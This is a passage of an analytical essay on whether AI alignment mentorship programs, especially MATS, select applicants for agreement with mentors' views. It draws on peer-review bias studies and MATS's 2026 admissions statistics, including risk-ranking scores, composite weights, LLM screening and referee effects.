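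The rule is easier to follow on a panel than in choosing a mentee, because a panelist can vote for a historian's project without supervising it. It works best when people agree on which field a proposal belongs to. But two alignment researchers may work in the same field and disagree about its standards, and then the rule doesn't determine whose standards to use. The interviews are mostly evidence of what panelists consider fair, and the applicants they rejected might have described the deliberations differently.

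### Three studies of reviewers' scores

To separate favoritism from good judgment, a researcher needs to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, estimated the quality of almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from the publications that came out of them and the citations these received. She could include rejected applications because scientists often apply for large NIH grants with nearly finished research and publish it whether or not they get the money, as she explains in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013).

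Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so related applicants would tend to score higher even without favoritism. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same number of committee members but to different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

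Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of a grant by 3.1% in the draft and 2.2% in the published version. These effects are small, since a 2.2% increase would raise a 20% chance to about 20.4%. But the estimates include only the extra influence of permanent members over temporary ones, so the total effect of having related reviewers may be larger.

Li could also tell bias from expertise, because they affect strong and weak applications differently. Suppose unrelated reviewers would fund 15% of weak applications and 25% of strong ones. Reviewers who were only biased toward their own area might fund 20% and 30%, which helps both groups equally. Reviewers who were only better informed might fund 10% and 30%, which hurts the weak applications. Li found that reviewers favored their own area and were also better at recognizing good work in it.

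Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In the published abstract, though, she says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If researchers in one area mostly cite each other, some of the reviewers' apparent expertise could be an ability to predict what their own colleagues will like.

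Bias may also discourage people from applying. Li told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their research and their applications. A study of submitted applications would miss this effect, just as a study of a mentor's applicants would miss the dissenters who never applied.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) got what looks like the opposite result in an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that was awarding small grants for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 short proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10. The team assigned the proposals at random and hid everyone's names. They measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of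 the evaluator's publications.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest pairs of evaluator and proposal scored 1.1 points lower than the most distant pairs. That is a large gap, since scores typically varied by only about 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and in how harshly evaluators scored. The researchers think that experts notice more about a proposal, and that much of what they notice is faults. But they didn't know the proposals' true quality, so the experts may have been too harsh or the other evaluators too generous.

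Very novel proposals also got lower scores, although a little novelty was associated with higher ones. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. If they aren't, mentors might similarly underrate an applicant who describes the alignment problem in an unusual way.

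Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether the research is valid, not whether it is new or important. It also accepts about 70% of submissions, so reviewers have little reason to do a friend a favor.

Teplitskiy and colleagues used co-authorship to measure how close reviewers were to a paper's authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, and a co-author of that reviewer was two steps away. Reviewers scored papers about 0.11 points higher for each step closer, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

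Reviewers two steps away were also more favorable than those further away, although neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suspect that the main cause is disagreement between schools of thought. Some neuroscientists, for example, believe that their field focuses too much on individual neurons and misses what happens when networks of them interact. Two people who share such a view are more likely to have colleagues in common, and may find each other's methods more convincing.

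This is plausible, but nobody asked the reviewers what they believed or separately measured how good the papers were. Authors could also suggest reviewers at the time. They had nominated more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed their papers, and presumably chose people who would like the work.

| Setting | What counted as close | Could evaluators see names? | Effect of being closer |
|---|---|---|---|
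| NIH grants | The reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | 2.2% better chance of a grant per related permanent member, and more accurate judgment |
| Medical school grants | Similar subject keywords | No | Up to 1.1 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| PLOS ONE papers | Few steps apart in the co-authorship network | Yes | About 0.11 points higher per step, on a scale from 1 to 4 |

### Topic, school of thought and social ties

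These results don't necessarily conflict, because two researchers can be close in one way and distant in another. The critic from the earlier example, who knows the mentor's work and rejects it, studies much the same topic as the mentor but belongs to a very different school of thought, while two old friends may work on unrelated topics.

Evaluators who know a topic well tend to score a proposal lower because they can see its flaws. The score tends to be higher when the evaluator belongs to the same school of thought as the author and so accepts the proposal's assumptions. Knowing the author probably raises the score too, unless the two are rivals.

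The same evaluators can produce opposite results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing a topic lowers a score by 1 point, sharing a school of thought raises it by 0.8, and knowing the author raises it by 0.5. If an experiment hides names and half of the evaluators who share a proposal's topic also share its school, sharing the topic lowers the score by 0.6 points on average (1 minus half of 0.8). But a former co-author who shares both the topic and the school, and can see the name, gives a score 0.3 points higher than a stranger from another field would (0.8 + 0.5 − 1).

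Boudreau and colleagues removed the effect of acquaintance by hiding names, and their keywords couldn't distinguish allies from opponents. Co-authors, by contrast, usually share a topic, know each other and agree on a good deal. Li's citation measure is harder to interpret because people cite both work they admire and work they want to refute. NIH reviewers could also see the applicants' names and discuss the applications with each other, which Boudreau and colleagues give as reasons why her result is hard to compare with theirs.

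None of the three studies measured agreement between evaluators and applicants. Researchers would have to ask both what they believe, then compare the scores of pairs who work on the same topic and have never met.

### Does similarity make for better mentoring?

Mentors would have a better case for choosing like-minded people if agreement improved mentoring, and mentees seem to think it does. *What Makes a Good Match?* reports a survey of 565 life sciences doctoral students at 70 US universities. The students rated statements such as "My mentor and I see things in the same way", along with the support they received and the quality of the relationship. Those who felt they shared attitudes, beliefs and values with their mentor reported better mentoring. Having a mentor of the same gender, race or ethnicity made no clear difference.

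It also didn't matter whether students had tried out the laboratory before joining or had gone straight to one mentor. This is a little surprising, since a trial period should let both sides find out whether they get along.

An earlier review of 173 studies, cited in *What Makes a Good Match?*, found the same pattern in workplaces and youth programs as well as universities. In academic settings, perceived similarity correlated at 0.64 with career support and at 0.75 with encouragement and friendship. But fewer than a quarter of the studies covered academic settings, and few of those were about graduate students.

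Correlations this high are suspicious when the same person provides both answers. In the survey of doctoral students, mentees rated the similarity and the mentoring at the same time, and a student who likes their mentor will probably feel that they have a lot in common.

There is some evidence that good mentoring precedes a feeling of similarity. *Distinguishing stable from changing components of psychological similarity in undergraduates’ mentoring relationships* reports repeated surveys of the same students. Early increases in perceived similarity predicted more support later in the same academic year, but support also consistently predicted a stronger feeling of similarity later, both within a year and from one year to the next. Supportive mentors may therefore have mentees who feel similar to them even if they didn't select for similarity. *What Makes a Good Match?* also cites a study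 in which structured activities helped mentees discover what they had in common with their mentors, and the relationships improved.

More importantly, these surveys measure how mentees feel about the relationship, not how good their research is. Students rated statements such as "My mentor values me as a person". A mentee could give a mentor excellent marks after they spent three enjoyable months on a hopeless idea, and might give worse marks to a mentor who kept finding holes in the results, even if that criticism led to a better paper. MATS's survey of its alumni has the same limitation.

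It is also unclear whether "seeing things in the same way" includes framing. A student could agree with a mentor about honesty, working hours and what makes a good experiment and still think the mentor's main theory is wrong. The survey gives mentors a reason to look for people they get along with, but those people might include a student who disagrees with their theory.

### What carries over to alignment

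Mentors, like Rivera's recruiters, have to work with the people they choose. Peer reviewers don't, so they can't justify favoring a like-minded author by saying that a dissenter would be harder to supervise. If reviewers still favor their own school of thought, mentors probably do too, and more strongly, because they also have practical reasons to.

Within a stream, almost everyone applies to work on the mentor's topic. The mentor's expertise may make them a harsh judge, as in the medical school experiment, but they will be about equally harsh with all applicants, so this should have little effect on the ranking. Applicants still differ in their school of thought and in how well they know the mentor, and PLOS ONE reviewers seem to have favored authors who were close to them in those ways.

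Even a slight preference matters when places are scarce. Suppose half the applicants share the mentor's framing, both halves are equally able, and the mentor's scores follow a bell curve. If agreement adds a fifth of a standard deviation to an applicant's score, like-minded applicants get about 55% of the places when the mentor accepts one applicant in three, and about 60% when the mentor accepts one in twenty. The size of the bonus is invented, because nobody has measured it for alignment mentors.

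An NIH committee has 15 to 30 permanent members and another 10 to 20 temporary ones, so one member's preferences have little effect unless others share them. A stream often has only one mentor, whose preferences decide who is selected. That mentor's judgment is likely to be unreliable. Agreement between PLOS ONE reviewers of the same paper was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Those reviewers only had to judge whether finished research was valid, while mentors have to predict what research an applicant will do.

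Journals and funders often deal with favoritism by excluding reviewers who are close to the author or applicant. A stream can't easily do this, because the person who will supervise the mentee needs some say in the choice. Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that excluding close reviewers is enough even for journals, since people with no direct connection can still belong to the same school of thought. They recommend recruiting reviewers from different professional networks, which is hard in a field where many possible reviewers know each other.

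Li's test of whether the evaluators were right is the hardest part to transfer to alignment mentoring. She could compare NIH reviewers' decisions with later citations, even for rejected applicants. Many applicants to alignment fellowships have published little or nothing, and alignment researchers disagree about which publications are progress. A mentor may not recognize excellent work that a rejected dissenter later does within another agenda.

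## Should a program require applicants to share its view of AI risk?

A program can be neutral between its mentors' agendas and still require applicants to believe that AI may cause a catastrophe. This requirement would select different people than a mentor's preference for like-minded mentees would. The epidemiologist from the earlier example, who worries about AI-assisted pandemics but has never thought about hidden goals, would pass. The critic would fail despite knowing the mentor's work thoroughly, because he or she thinks the worry is mistaken. The philosopher could pass or fail, since someone can think disaster very unlikely and still want to prevent it.

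Other charities have similar expectations. A cancer charity will probably want researchers who care about curing cancer, whichever theory of tumors they favor. But nobody disputes that cancer kills people, whereas alignment researchers are trying to find out how large the danger from AI is.

### Reasons to require concern

MATS tells applicants that it is a philanthropically funded nonprofit whose only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks. It therefore wants people committed to that goal, "not just a general career in AI". Donors who gave money to prevent a catastrophe could reasonably object to training people who don't believe there is a risk of one.

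Such people might even make things worse. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied on MATS's behalf to critics who thought AI safety programs were growing too fast. They feared, among other things, that the programs would help advance AI capabilities because some trainees would go on to make AI systems more powerful.

Kidd thought most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a field like machine learning or physics. Kidd also estimated that one more median fellow working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers do unimportant work.

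By that estimate, harm from capabilities work is a fairly small part of the case for a mission filter. If a fellow who will work on capabilities takes a place from someone who would have worked on safety, the field loses one safety researcher, and the capabilities work does as much harm as losing another tenth to fifth of one. The lost safety researcher therefore accounts for at least 83% of the damage (1 / 1.2). But the estimate is for median researchers, and an exceptional engineer could contribute much more to a leading AI company.

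It's unclear how many fellows end up in capabilities work. The quarter of pre-2026 alumni who don't work in AI safety or security may include capabilities researchers, but also students and people who have left AI.

Some applicants may feign concern about AI risk to get free training, a stipend and an introduction to well-known researchers. Asking what they believe won't stop them, because, like Prendergast's yes men, they can find out which answer the program wants. A burden that falls on every applicant, whatever they write, is harder to get around. MATS deliberately had such "barriers to entry" in 2023. According to Kidd, its grants were significantly smaller than what the median fellow could have earned in an industry internship, and the application demanded serious thought about complex AI safety questions. So the long essays were partly meant to put people off. But low pay also deters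 people with debts or children, and long essays deter people who doubt the mentor's agenda, including some who care a great deal about AI risk.

In a memo, Chris Ackerman argues that MATS should filter more aggressively, apparently with the fellows who complete the program in mind. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* mentions the memo but doesn't give Ackerman's reasons.

*Simon Lermen's Shortform* suggests testing applicants' familiarity with the safety literature, perhaps by having them explain one prominent thinker's basic views without the internet or a language model. Lermen would be very impressed by someone who could set out the main points of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI. Lermen favors such a test because AI can now do much of the implementation, so researchers' understanding of the problem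 matters more.

The critic would easily pass Lermen's test, since explaining a view doesn't require believing it, while the epidemiologist would fail even though she shares the program's concern. A program that wants both knowledge and concern would have to test for them separately.

### What a mission filter could cost

A program that tries to select applicants who are concerned about AI risk may instead select those who have read the same websites as the people running it. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on specialist job boards, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Kidd wrote that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and that MATS required them to know about as much as the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals would teach. For summer 2023 it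 also advertised on Twitter and YouTube, though it expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker. MATS still tells applicants that they should already be familiar with AI risk models. This expectation probably excludes many people who are worried, since Field's survey found that concern was much more common among AI experts than familiarity with one of AI safety's central ideas.

Asking applicants to rank risks has a similar problem. Suppose a program ranks loss of control first, followed by pandemics, concentration of power, cyberattacks and misinformation, and scores applicants by the percentage of pairs of risks they put in the same order. The epidemiologist puts loss of control last but otherwise agrees, so she gets four of the ten pairs wrong and scores 60. The critic thinks all five risks are wildly exaggerated, but has read enough to guess the order and scores 100. The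 order and the scoring rule are invented, but any ranking shows only which risks someone considers larger than others, not how large they think each one is.

A mission filter may also exclude people who would question the program's premises. In 2023, *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* described alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers haven't settled on basic theories and methods. The letter argued that independent alignment researchers therefore need to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science, and that fellows were unlikely to absorb this from their mentors in a few months, especially as some mentors are much better at it than others.

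The letter asked for more seminars on these subjects and made no request about admissions. But if the field's foundations are this unsettled, a program has good reason to admit some people who will examine them, and a mission filter rejects some of those people.

How much this matters depends on what the fellows will do afterwards. One person who replied to the letter said that part of MATS's mission is to place people at organizations such as Redwood and Anthropic. The letter writer agreed that someone joining a team with a clear agenda has much less need for philosophy of science. A program may lose little by rejecting skeptics if it mostly supplies such teams, but could lose more if it hopes its alumni will start new agendas. The letter writer also expected AI to produce a lot of the future research and wanted more people who could find its weaknesses, a job for which the critic would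 be a strong candidate.

MATS answered that it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios. Its examples included interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and research on preventing conflict between AI systems. This protects MATS if one agenda turns out to be hopeless, but less so if the agendas share a mistaken premise, because they could then all fail together.

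MATS has also tried to stop fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. Kidd describes seminars with opposing views, housing that mixes people from different streams, and advice to "download but don't defer" when learning how a mentor thinks. A month into the in-person program, fellows had to write down which threat they were targeting and how their project would help. These measures probably encourage fellows to argue about agendas, but MATS selected those fellows for wanting to reduce catastrophic risk.

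The philanthropic argument doesn't clearly justify excluding critics, either. A donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk might pay someone to find out whether one risk is small, because if it is, the money could go to a larger one. Funding a critic for this reason makes sense only if they are willing to do the research honestly and publish the result whichever way it turns out, and the same is true of funding a believer.

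### The theory-of-change score

MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 cohort to rank AI risks and gave each a theory-of-change score from 0 to 100, based on how closely their ranking matched its reference order. In an unsigned analysis from May 2026, MATS compared the scores of 2,199 applicants with their outcomes to help plan the next intake.

| Applicants by score | Average score | Invited to a work test or interview | Ranked by at least one stream | Ranked, as a share of those invited |
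|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

MATS's analysis doesn't include the last column, which is calculated from the numbers of people behind the previous two columns. Streams ranked applicants in the highest fifth about four times as often as those in the lowest fifth, but still left 85% of the highest fifth unranked.

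The score had an AUC of 0.646 (95% interval 0.607 to 0.688) for predicting whether at least one stream would rank an applicant. Among 791 applicants on the Empirical track who reached the mentor stage, the AUC was 0.612 (0.562 to 0.661). MATS concludes that most of the effect arises before the mentor stage, because low scorers are less likely to reach it.

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. The second AUC's advantage over guessing is about three-quarters of the first's (0.112 compared with 0.146), and the intervals overlap widely. Mentors may never have considered some of the 791, since MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts only 638 Empirical applicants who reached the streams. But that doesn't affect the last column of the table, which covers only people whom a stream had already invited to a work test or interview. Among them, about half of the highest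 fifth were ranked, compared with a quarter of the lowest, so some of the association must arise after the central screening.

This still doesn't show that mentors prefer people who agree with MATS about risk. A well-read applicant may know both which risks the field takes most seriously and how to talk about a mentor's research. A very able applicant may do better on both the ranking and the work test. And an applicant who studies what MATS wants may also study what a mentor wants before an interview. Any of these would produce the same pattern even if mentors didn't care how applicants rank the risks. The analysis also doesn't report whether mentors could see the score.

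MATS has a little evidence about the role of knowledge, because it also asked applicants what kinds of involvement they had had in AI safety and for how long. The number of kinds barely predicted whether a stream ranked them (AUC 0.525). The length of their involvement predicted this better (0.597), but only 1,235 people gave a usable answer. If the theory-of-change score measured only contact with the AI safety community, the number of kinds should probably have been a better predictor. But as MATS points out, the count can't distinguish one substantial commitment from several superficial ones.

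To see how much the score overlaps with ability, MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* adds it to the composite of research, technical and soft skills. Among the 791, this raises the AUC by 0.028, from 0.678 to 0.705 after rounding, and the interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.062) includes zero. Such a small gain seems to suggest that the score mostly repeats what the composite already measures. However, two completely unrelated scores would produce almost the same gain. If both follow bell curves, their combined AUC comes from

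z² = z₁² + z₂²

where each z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share equal to the AUC below it. The composite's AUC of 0.678 gives 0.462 and the theory-of-change score's 0.612 gives 0.285. The combined z is then 0.543, which is an AUC of 0.706. The theory-of-change score therefore probably measures something the composite misses, although the interval is wide enough to allow complete overlap. That something could still be a kind of ability, since the composite is far from a perfect measure.

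Conformity is harder to check. The highest-scoring fifth of applicants averaged 94.8, so many reproduced the reference order almost exactly. Some presumably agreed with that order, and others may have worked out what MATS wanted to see.

### Did a low score get anyone rejected?

It is unknown whether MATS used the score to reject people. MATS calls the ranking question "a cheap and effective screen" and recommends keeping it, but doesn't mention a minimum score for summer 2026. In its overall recommendations, MATS also says not to trust the score blindly.

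The largest central cut, which removed 1,187 people, probably didn't use the theory-of-change score directly. MATS attributes the cut to the composite score. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the composite formula for the Empirical track, and it doesn't include the theory-of-change score. The policy and governance tracks replace technical skill with analytical communication, and MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* doesn't list the theory-of-change score among their criteria either.

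The score could have affected the first screen, but that screen can't explain the whole difference between the lowest and highest fifths. MATS collected the risk rankings at that stage, when a language model rejected people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, based on a form that covered motivation, background and experience. The screen removed only 212 people. Even if all of them came from the lowest fifth, streams would have ranked only 17 of the remaining 237 people in that fifth, or 7%, which is less than half the rate in the highest fifth.

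If MATS had set a minimum score that rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, it would have avoided further review of 449 applications, but mentors would have lost 17 people whom at least one stream wanted. Rejecting the lowest two-fifths would have lost 40, about a fifth of everyone the streams ranked. Some of those 40 may have been people who would question the program's premises, or they may simply have been careless with the form.

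There is also little evidence that screening for commitment finds better researchers. In the two cohorts before summer 2026, central reviewers rated applicants' "AI safety motivation". MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares those ratings and other application data with mentors' later evaluations of 67 fellows in one cohort and 55 in the other. It mentions reviewers' ratings of research independence as a promising predictor, but not their ratings of motivation. The mentors' evaluations included mission alignment, which should have made any link to motivation easier to detect. But the samples are small, and the fellows had all passed selection, so they may have differed too little in motivation for a link to show.

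MATS's main evidence for the ranking question is that applicants' answers predict which of them mentors will want. If mentors already favor people who share their view of the risks, a screen that predicts mentors' choices well will favor those people too.

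## Does central admission reduce selection for agreement?

A program that doesn't want mentors to favor applicants who agree with them can make some of the selection decisions itself. It can screen applicants before mentors see them, as MATS now does, or admit people first and find them mentors afterwards, as a few other fellowships do.

MATS introduced central review gradually. It added a partial version for winter 2026, but central review did not decide who would reach the streams until summer 2026. The change may have been less orderly than this, because MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* describes selection for summer 2025 as fully decentralized, yet MATS also has central reviewers' scores for people in that cohort.

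In summer 2026, language models graded everyone who passed the first screen against fixed criteria. But the streams still made the final ranking.

### Why screening first may change very little

In the invented example from the discussion of peer review, half the applicants share the mentors' framing, and agreement adds a fifth of a standard deviation to their scores. If mentors with that preference chose 126 people directly from the 1,991 who passed the first screen, about 60% of the places would go to like-minded applicants.

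If the program sends the mentors only the 804 ablest applicants, they still pick the same 126 people, because their bar is so much higher than the program's that everyone they would have picked is still available. If the program instead chose the 804 at random, the mentors would have to accept 16% of applicants rather than 6%, and the like-minded share would fall to about 58%. The share falls to 50% only if the program picks all 126 itself, on ability alone.

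The calculation treats all the mentors as one person and assumes that everyone judges ability perfectly. Still, screening changes who gets in only when it removes people the mentors would have chosen, and a good screen removes few of them.

Screening might still help indirectly, by giving better evidence to mentors who would otherwise take agreement as a sign of ability.

### What the central score rewards

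A central score can also favor like-minded people without anyone intending it. For the Empirical track, which 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants chose, the score was

0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

on a scale from 0 to 4. Half of the technical part was machine learning engineering, 30% was software engineering and 20% was mathematics. Before adding up the parts, MATS multiplied the research score by a relevance multiplier, which was 1.0 for people whose experience directly matched their chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

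Suppose an applicant scores 4 for research, 3 for technical skill and 3 for soft skills. With direct experience, the total is 2.0 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 3.5. With adjacent experience it is 3.2, and with distant experience 2.7. The 0.8 difference between direct and distant experience is larger than the gap between Empirical applicants who reached the streams and those whom the central score kept out. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports averages of 2.46 and 1.78 for these two groups, a gap of 0.68.

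The multiplier depends on an applicant's related experience, not their beliefs. The bank engineer from the earlier example would get full credit in an interpretability stream for having used probes, despite rejecting the mentor's framing. The philosopher, who accepts the framing but has no such experience, would probably get 60% credit. The epidemiologist would lose 40% of her research score if she chose interpretability, and nothing if she chose a stream on biological risks.

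Applicants with direct experience may still be more likely to share the mentors' framing. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, half of them with direct experience. The framing is shared by 70% of the experienced half and 30% of the others, or 50% overall. If the score lets through 300 people with direct experience and 100 without, 240 of those 400 share the framing, or 60%. A mentor who then chose at random would have an inbreeding homophily index of 0.2 relative to everyone who applied, even though nobody had asked applicants what they believed. MATS hasn't published data that could replace these invented shares.

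MATS set the composite weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* used data on 480 Empirical applicants to find the weights that would best predict the streams' choices. Streams ranked 65 of those applicants.

| Component | Weight MATS used | Weight implied by the streams' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research, after the multiplier | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
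| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The implied weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, but the intervals around the two figures overlap heavily. Adopting these weights would make the central score a slightly better predictor of mentors' preferences, and so a weaker check on them.

MATS also tried other multipliers and concluded that the current ones are "essentially optimal", because none of the others raised the AUC by more than 0.01. But the highest multiplier it tried for distant experience was 0.70, so it never tested removing the discount. It also tested only people who had reached the streams, some of them with help from the multiplier. It is therefore unclear whether discounting distant experience helps to find good researchers.

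Central review also considered individual streams' agendas. A language model compared each application with a description of a stream's work and recommended whether that stream should consider the applicant. Streams could see this recommendation but didn't have to follow it. The model might have recommended applicants more often if they happened to describe their interests in the stream's own terms.

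In practice, the model recommended almost everyone. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream they applied to, and the model favored 91% of them. It had favored 97.7% of the pairings in which the stream went on to rank the applicant, which is not far above its overall rate. Only 3.0% of its favorable recommendations led to a ranking. The rate was 5.9% for strong recommendations, 2.1% for lukewarm ones and 0.7% for rejections. The recommendations therefore somewhat predicted which applicants streams would rank, but the streams still did nearly all of the choosing.

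### What the streams did with the screened applicants

Streams in different research areas looked for different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each part of the central score affected an applicant's chance of being on a stream's list. In the table below, 2.0 would mean that an applicant one standard deviation higher on that skill had twice the odds of being listed, with the other skills held equal. Figures below 1 mean lower odds.

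| Research area | Related research | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| AI control and oversight | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Interpretability streams favored mathematicians much more than other streams did, but mathematics made up only 7% of the central score. Central review may therefore have rejected some applicants interpretability mentors would have chosen. If mathematicians tend to share those mentors' framing, this would have reduced selection for agreement, though only by accident, and possibly by turning away good researchers.

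The figures are rough because streams in each area ranked between 41 and 60 people, MATS gives no margins of error for the individual skills, and an applicant could count in more than one area. The figures also cover only skills, so they would look the same whether a mentor wants mathematicians because the work needs mathematics or because the mentor thinks mathematicians have the right idea about alignment.

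MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of its applicants with their ranking by central score. Across 25 streams, the correlation ranged from −0.60 (the stream mostly preferred people with lower scores) to +0.88 (the two rankings were almost the same). MATS concludes that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the score, and suggests talking to those with negative correlations.

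But most of these streams ranked only 5 to 13 people. If a stream's order has nothing to do with the central score, the correlation for n people still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

Chance alone would give these correlations a standard deviation of 0.50 for lists of five people and 0.33 for lists of ten. For the 25 actual lists, given their lengths, it would be about 0.41, and the observed standard deviation is 0.42. So the correlations give no good reason to think that the streams differ at all in this respect, let alone that a mentor with a negative correlation is choosing people for agreement. The average correlation is 0.15, so streams may have slightly preferred higher scorers among the people they wanted, but the comparison leaves out everyone they didn't want.

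### People the score would have kept out

Some applicants reached the streams despite low central scores, and their results give an idea of whom a stricter screen would have removed. One of the three groups of these applicants had strong coding scores, and five of its members got onto a stream's list.

A second group had trained with Neel Nanda. Of 23 who were also in the main MATS process, nine passed the central screen and 14 didn't. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed (56%) and eight of the 14 who didn't (57%), so among people Nanda had already picked out, passing the screen made no visible difference to whether a stream ranked them.

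The eight may have got in through Nanda's own admissions process. If so, their admission is mainly evidence that Nanda wanted people he had already trained. They may be excellent researchers whom the score underrated, or they may share Nanda's ideas about research. MATS didn't compare its scores with Nanda's own rankings, so outsiders can't tell. Either way, central review can do little about the preferences of a mentor who has a separate admissions process.

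The language model's advice about particular streams brought in a third group of 133 people. Fifteen of them got in only because it recommended them for Nanda's stream. Streams ranked 13 of the other 118, or 11%, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants who reached the streams. That share is modest, but the central score would have rejected these people.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* suggests a stricter cutoff, which would turn away roughly the lowest-scoring 30% to 40% of the Empirical applicants who had reached the streams, on the grounds that mentors almost never want them. The figures in the same analysis don't support that claim. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth, compared with 38% in the highest.

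A cutoff at 30% would have excluded 32 of the 130 people the streams ranked in this sample, and a cutoff at 40% would have excluded 33. Many of these people were probably exceptions like Nanda's trainees, since no stream wanted the lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. A cutoff without exceptions would restrict mentors far more than the 2026 process did. Whether it would admit more dissenters depends on what the excluded people believe, which MATS didn't ask.

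### Referees from the field

In summer 2026, each applicant could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who named someone from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the rest.

Part of that difference is an artifact, because the 7.2% group includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom had dropped out or failed early. Streams ranked 8.9% of the people who had at least one referee but none from AI safety. People with a referee from the field were therefore still about twice as likely to be ranked.

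| Type of referee | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organization | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Part of the difference arose after the central screen. Among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, those ranked by at least one stream were about 14 percentage points more likely to have an AI safety referee than those ranked by none.

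Mentors may have trusted these referees because they knew them, as Posselt found in doctoral admissions. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization have also usually worked in the field, so they may be more skilled. A third possibility is that they learned the field's framing along with the skills, which would make it easier for a mentor to agree with them. The first two reasons could be fair to dissenters if dissenters can get the same referees. But people who think the field is mistaken are less likely to have worked in it, and so less likely to have such a referee.

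Preferring these applicants would be easier to justify if they did better in the program. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the winter 2026 cohort, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee and 7.31 to the 54 without one. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing whether they had such a referee didn't improve predictions based on central reviewers' scores. Those scores included a rating of AI safety motivation, so the reviewers may already have given credit for the same connections.

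Nine fellows with academic referees from other sciences had the highest average, 7.90. The 40 with academic referees in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for everyone else, even though streams in the next cohort were more likely to rank people with AI or machine learning referees. Groups this small can easily differ by chance. The nine may also have averaged higher because someone like a physicist with no contacts in AI had to be exceptional to get in.

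MATS recommends making it more obvious to mentors which applicants have an AI safety referee, calling this the easiest way to tell whether someone is "in the field". That would probably make central review less neutral, since mentors might give the connection more weight. There is no evidence that knowing about the connection adds to what central reviewers already know.

### Mentors' ratings before and after

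If central review had changed who gets in, mentors might have noticed a difference in their fellows. MATS has ratings for four cohorts, and the last was selected with partial central review. Each rating averages four scores out of ten.

| Cohort | Central review | Fellows rated | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | No | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | No | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
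| Summer 2025 | No | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | Partial | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

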